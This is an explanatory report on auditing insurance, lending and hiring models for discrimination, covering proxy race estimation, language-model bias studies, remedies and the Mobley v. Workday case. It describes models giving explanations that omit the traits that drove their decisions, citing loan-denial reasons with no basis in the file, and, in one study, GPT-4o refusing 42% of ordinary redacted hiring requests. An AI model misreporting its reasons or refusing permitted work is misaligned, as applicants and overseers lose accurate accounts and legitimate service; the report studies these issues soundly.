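The Illinois audit used the racial makeup of zip codes, but Colorado's draft requires a guess about each applicant. The method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for their first name and address:

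P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

The ∝ sign means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results for all races so that they add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's first name is three times as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The result for white is 0.6 × 1 × 1, or 0.6, and the result for Black is 0.4 × 3 × 4, or 4.8. The two add up to 5.4, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 4.8 / 5.4, or 89%.

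This calculation assumes that, within each race, names are unrelated to where people live. That often isn't true, partly because relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other. The method also doesn't estimate disability, religion or sexual orientation, which the 2021 law protects too.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* uses records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to measure the effect of wrong guesses about race. The researchers assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex, and used BIFSG to label them with their most likely race. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% were Black. But the method labeled only 65% of all Black voters as Black, and 32% as white.

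Voters who identified themselves as Black faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than those who identified themselves as white. Labeling some voters with the wrong race should shrink this gap, because it mixes the groups. With the mislabeled people included, the group labeled Black would pay $2.08 a month more than the true white average, and the group labeled white would pay $0.37 more, so the apparent gap would be only $1.71.

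The gap between the groups as BIFSG labeled them was $3.42, larger than the true gap. BIFSG's errors were related to premiums because both depend partly on address. The method is more likely to label a Black voter white in a mostly white area, where premiums tend to be lower, and a white voter Black in a mostly Black area, where premiums tend to be higher. The labels therefore partly measured neighborhood instead of race. Controlling for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of each zip code reduced both gaps, but the one based on labels was still about 31% too large. For Hispanic and Asian voters, using the labels or true race gave similar results after these controls.

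Errors of this size could decide whether an insurer passes. With a limit of 5%, a true gap of 4% would look like 5.2% if the labels exaggerated it as much as they did in North Carolina. If only the mixing effect applied, a true gap of 6% would look like 3.9%.

It is hard to predict which error a Colorado insurer would face. Premiums in the North Carolina study varied only by zip code, age and sex, so location had an unusually large effect. Location probably matters less in life insurance, so the mixing effect might dominate there and hide real gaps.

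Regulators could avoid much of the guesswork by letting a trusted third party hold people's own answers about their race and run the test without giving those answers to the insurer. The study suggests this, and the UK government has considered it too. It would work only if enough customers agreed to answer, and if those who did were similar to those who didn't.

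## Language models that read a whole file

California's approved list, Michigan's bans and Colorado's draft test all depend on inputs being columns in a table. A regulator can name a column, and an insurer can delete it and refit its model. But an employer that screens applicants with a language model may give it a résumé, a cover letter and an interview transcript, none of which is divided into separate inputs.

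Suppose a cover letter contains the sentence "While on maternity leave, I kept the accounts for my parish and taught its Tagalog class." The employer wants to know about the bookkeeping, but the sentence also reveals the applicant's sex, that she has a child, and probably her religion and ethnic origin. Deleting the sentence to hide those details would remove the bookkeeping too.

A language model also uses associations from outside the file. An insurer's pricing model learns from the insurer's own claims, whereas a language model has already learned from large amounts of text which names, colleges and hobbies go with which kinds of people, and what others write about those people. The employer usually didn't train the model and has no coefficients to inspect, so it can't easily look for proxies by fitting the model with and without race.

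Images raise the same difficulty. In the Polish study of house photographs, annotators turned each picture into seven features, and a regulator could have banned any of them. A regulator can't do that when a model works from the picture itself, because there is no list of features to choose from.

### Traits that nobody supplied

In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported that image models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. Differences in body size and disease did not explain the models' performance. The researchers had trained these models to predict race, so the study did not show that a diagnostic model would use information about race.

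A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models act on this kind of hidden information. They gave models texts in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials.

Résumés can reveal an applicant's ethnicity and sex even after an employer removes the names. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for real jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They tested 18 models, and those they asked to guess the applicant's background scored at least 0.925 out of 1 for ethnicity and 0.911 for sex. Hobbies and activities mostly indicated sex, while languages were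 enough to indicate ethnicity.

If an employer deletes the languages from a résumé, other details may still reveal the applicant's background. Tan and colleagues didn't measure how much those details reveal on their own, because they removed languages last in their tests. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 Australian résumés that all listed only English. Nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Both studies inserted the cues deliberately, so an ordinary résumé may reveal less.

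Even the choice between neutral words can reveal an applicant's sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and then stripped of explicit and gendered wording. A simple classifier that counted words could often still identify the applicant's sex, though it did little better than chance on ethnicity. Applicants who have a chatbot write their résumés could therefore reveal their sex without knowing it.

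### Do models act on these traits?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent test of names, found that the direction of the effect has changed. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs, and only the name differed within each pair. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the applicant with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443, a difference of 2.1% of all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Most later models also favored women. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

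These prompts contained little about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps when they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female applicants. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

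How selective a model is could matter, because many models otherwise accept almost everyone. If two versions of an applicant score 90 and 89.5, both pass a cut-off of 70, but only one passes a cut-off of 89.7. This may partly explain why Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on hiring. In their tests, the average difference between minority and Anglo applicants was under 0.13 points out of 100, and most models shortlisted everyone.

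Other tasks produce gaps in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five older models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. All five models gave higher average estimates for men in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Racial differences were less consistent.

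The men's and women's versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" and "people manager". When Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect, and the wording accounted for the rest. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so the part of the gap due to wording isn't clearly bias.

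In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from five states, all of which lenders had denied. The applications came from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers made a second version of each with the same finances but the details of a nearby, mostly White neighborhood of similar income. The prompt gave the minority percentage of the neighborhood's population, but not the applicant's race. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version more often. The gap was widest for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where one model denied 54.7% of the minority-neighborhood versions and 34.0% of the others.

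That model was Llama-3.1-8B, which also had the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. A model can therefore favor a group in one task and penalize people from that group's neighborhoods in another. An employer or lender learns little from a certificate that a model passed a test with names, unless the test used the same task, kind of file and instructions as the employer or lender will use.

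### Explanations that leave out the input

When a model writes out its reasoning before a decision, it may leave out an input that affected the outcome. Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet on 63 résumés where changing the signs of race or sex had reversed the decision, and found that none of the explanations mentioned either trait.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions:

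1. A language model looks at a few files and proposes traits that might affect decisions.
2. It writes two versions of each file, one with more of the trait and one with less.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The researchers flag a trait if it shifts decisions by more than chance would, but the reasons cite it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

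The researchers applied this method to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Every effect of sex that the models didn't mention favored women, and every such effect of race or ethnicity favored minorities. The search also found traits that nobody had listed in advance. Two models approved more loans when the application was in formal language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. In one pair of loan files, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision after the researchers changed a sentence about religion. The model discussed the applicant's debts in both explanations, treating them as a fatal problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other.

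The method is reasonably sensitive. It detected 34 of 40 cases in which the researchers had secretly instructed a model to be biased. But it can find only traits that the first model proposes. A trait's effect can also be harmful even when the model mentions the trait in its reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unstated effects, partly because it discussed applicants' race openly.

The law also requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. Agarwal and colleagues had their models choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government. The files contained no credit history, yet a model adapted for finance gave credit history as a reason in 52.6% of denials for Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched White ones. Mistral-7B denied both versions at nearly the same rate, but for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York it gave the reason "Other" in 51.3%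 of denials, compared with 7.7% for the White versions. Reasons like these don't tell applicants what to fix, and someone with a good credit record could waste months trying to repair it.

### Telling the model to ignore a trait

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate. This worked in earlier, simpler experiments, and Karvonen and Marks reproduced that result. When they kept the same instructions but added more detail about the company, the racial gap for one Mistral model rose from 2 points to 11.

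Agarwal and colleagues tried several instructions. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighborhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

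No instruction helped every model, and the best result still left a gap of 5.6 points. When told to ignore the neighborhood, Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority neighborhoods. A general instruction to be fair widened Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

These models are small, and the researchers didn't use the prompt format they were trained on, which could make the instructions less effective. The files also lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighborhood than they otherwise would. Still, deleting the fields for the neighborhood's minority share and relative income would have eliminated the gap, because the two versions were otherwise identical. When the unwanted input is a column, a lender should delete it instead of asking the model to ignore it.

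### Redacting the text first

Since January 2025, California law has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports and criminal histories that have been redacted to remove direct signs of anyone's race. A second review then uses the full file, and the prosecutor must record the reason for any change in the decision. In an earlier trial at a large district attorney's office, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues (2021) used software to redact the reports, and human readers found it hard to guess a suspect's race from them. Charging rates barely changed, but the researchers had found little sign of unequal treatment at that office beforehand.

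That result is good for human readers, but a language model may pick up cues that people miss. A school, church or bus route can indicate a neighborhood without an address, so a rule that names one field, like the Illinois clause on zip codes, addresses only part of the problem.

Redaction looks most effective in experiments where the name is the only cue. In a Japanese hiring experiment, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), the men's and women's files were word for word the same except for the names, so redacting the names had to remove any gap between their scores. With names visible, women scored 0.139 points higher than men, and redaction removed 0.135 of that. The study's more useful finding may be that GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name, so an employer should check that a model still works on redacted files.

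Real files contain many other cues. Karvonen and Marks removed names but added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly White one of similar standing. The models again favored applicants whose files suggested they were Black. An employer could redact colleges too, but it would lose information about education. Chen and Xiao note that cues spread through ordinary prose can't be removed field by field, so an employer has to cut whole passages.

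### Deciding only on listed facts

An employer could approve a list of documents that a language model may read, such as résumés but not cover letters. This keeps some information out but doesn't control what the model infers from the rest. A regulator could instead approve a list of reasons the model may give for a decision. The nine mortgage reasons are already such a list, but the models picked reasons from it that had no basis in the file.

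A list of facts is closer to California's rule for car insurance. A model reads the file and fills in a form with entries such as years of bookkeeping, licenses held and software used. A separate formula then scores only the form, so two versions of a résumé that produce the same form always get the same score. An auditor can change the name on a résumé, compare the resulting forms entry by entry, and check each entry against the original.

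The form also turns the file back into a table. An employer with data on performance and protected characteristics could then use the methods developed for insurance to test each entry for a proxy effect and remove any effect found.

How well this works depends on the entries. "Holds a forklift license" is easy to check, but "communication skills, out of 5" lets the first model's associations affect the result again. Suppose the formula gives 10 points for each point of communication skill, and the model rates letters in African American English half a point lower. Applicants who write in that dialect then lose 5 points through an approved input. The model may also miss real qualifications more often in résumés with an unfamiliar layout or foreign job titles. Putting a file into fields doesn't help if the fields include information the decision shouldn't use, such as the names in the structured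 profiles that Gao and colleagues gave their models.

Reducing a file to a form loses any information that the form's designer didn't anticipate. Two loan applicants may each have missed three payments, but one has enclosed a letter showing that she missed them all during a hospital stay. If the form records only the number of missed payments, the lender can't tell the two apart. The lender could add an entry for documented emergencies, but someone has to think of it first. If a form counts only paid work, an applicant who kept her parish's accounts as a volunteer gets no credit for it. People with unusual careers or finances are likely to lose the most, and reading the whole file is most useful for them.

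A compromise would let the model read everything but only suggest new kinds of facts for the form. A person could then decide whether to approve each kind for all applicants. The model could still discover some useful facts, but decisions would be slower and require more staff.

### Editing the model's internal representations

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these numbers that encodes race or sex, and neutralized it. For race, they averaged the numbers for texts with signs of a White person and for texts with signs of a Black person. The difference between the averages, after some scaling, gives a direction. They then applied this formula throughout the model:

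v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (with length 1), and v · u measures how far v lies along u. The value b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If texts about Black applicants average 2 and texts about White applicants average 6, the midpoint is 4. Every résumé moves to 4 along u, including one that started at 5.5, and its components at right angles to u stay the same.

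This gives everyone the same middle value for the protected characteristic, as Pope and Sydnor's method does, but unlike their method, it doesn't correct the weight the model gives to other inputs, such as a gap between jobs.

In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when colleges were the only sign of race, although they had found the direction using other cues. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. An employer can't make this edit to a commercial model unless the developer allows access to its internals. The experiment covered only Black and White applicants and two sexes.

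Other work gives reasons for caution. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan in which a similar edit removed only about half the racial bias and didn't carry over well to differently worded prompts. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that racial bias was closely tied to a model's basic ability to recognize race, and that some edits that reduced bias by sex increased bias by race. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, but the models' internal signals of expertise did. A model with equal hiring rates could therefore still produce a gap between groups if an employer used it for another task, such as ranking applicants.

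### Changing one trait at a time

Most of these findings come from tests that change one trait and compare the decisions. An auditor can run these tests on text or tables without access to the model's internals. They are also the only practical way to check whether an instruction, a redaction or an edit has worked.

Small choices in the design of a test can create false results. Chen and Xiao had models choose between versions of the same applicant with and without added personal details. When they didn't allow ties, the models mostly picked whichever version came first, and one group seemed to succeed at only 39% of the rate of another. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal.

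It is also hard to change only one trait. A name can suggest class as well as race, and a college can suggest prestige. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check discarded 42% of the traits their system proposed, mainly because the edits to the files also changed something else.

These tests also can't detect every kind of disparate impact. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a gap between jobs, and 30% of women but 10% of men have one. Changing the applicant's sex never changes a decision, so the model passes, yet it rejects women three times as often as men. An auditor has to compare results across real applicants to detect that, as Colorado's draft would require for life insurance.

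### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on who is liable for such systems concerns Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley sued it in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. Workday wasn't the employer in any of these applications. In 2024 the court rejected the argument that it was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

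In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim against Workday. In March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants sue over disparate impact, HR Dive reported. That June she also let claims under California's employment law proceed, including those of people who lived and applied outside the state, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from California.

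The June ruling also revived a claim about inferred traits. A plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer alleges that the software can detect signs of illness in employment gaps and patterns of medical leave. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that Workday objected only that she wasn't allowed to add this theory, so the court hasn't decided whether the software does this. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to The American Bazaar. That doesn't fully answer her claim, because employment gaps are part of an applicant's work history.

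Workday also says it tests its products rigorously, but the plaintiffs can't see the data from its bias tests. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data, partly because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company can therefore test its results to protect itself legally without giving rejected applicants any evidence.

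The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that employers choose and configure the features themselves, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings.

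The research on language models gives some support to Workday's argument about configuration, because changing the company description or selectivity can create or remove a gap. But if courts require separate proof for each employer, a rejected applicant will rarely have enough data to show a disparate impact. No court has yet ruled whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.
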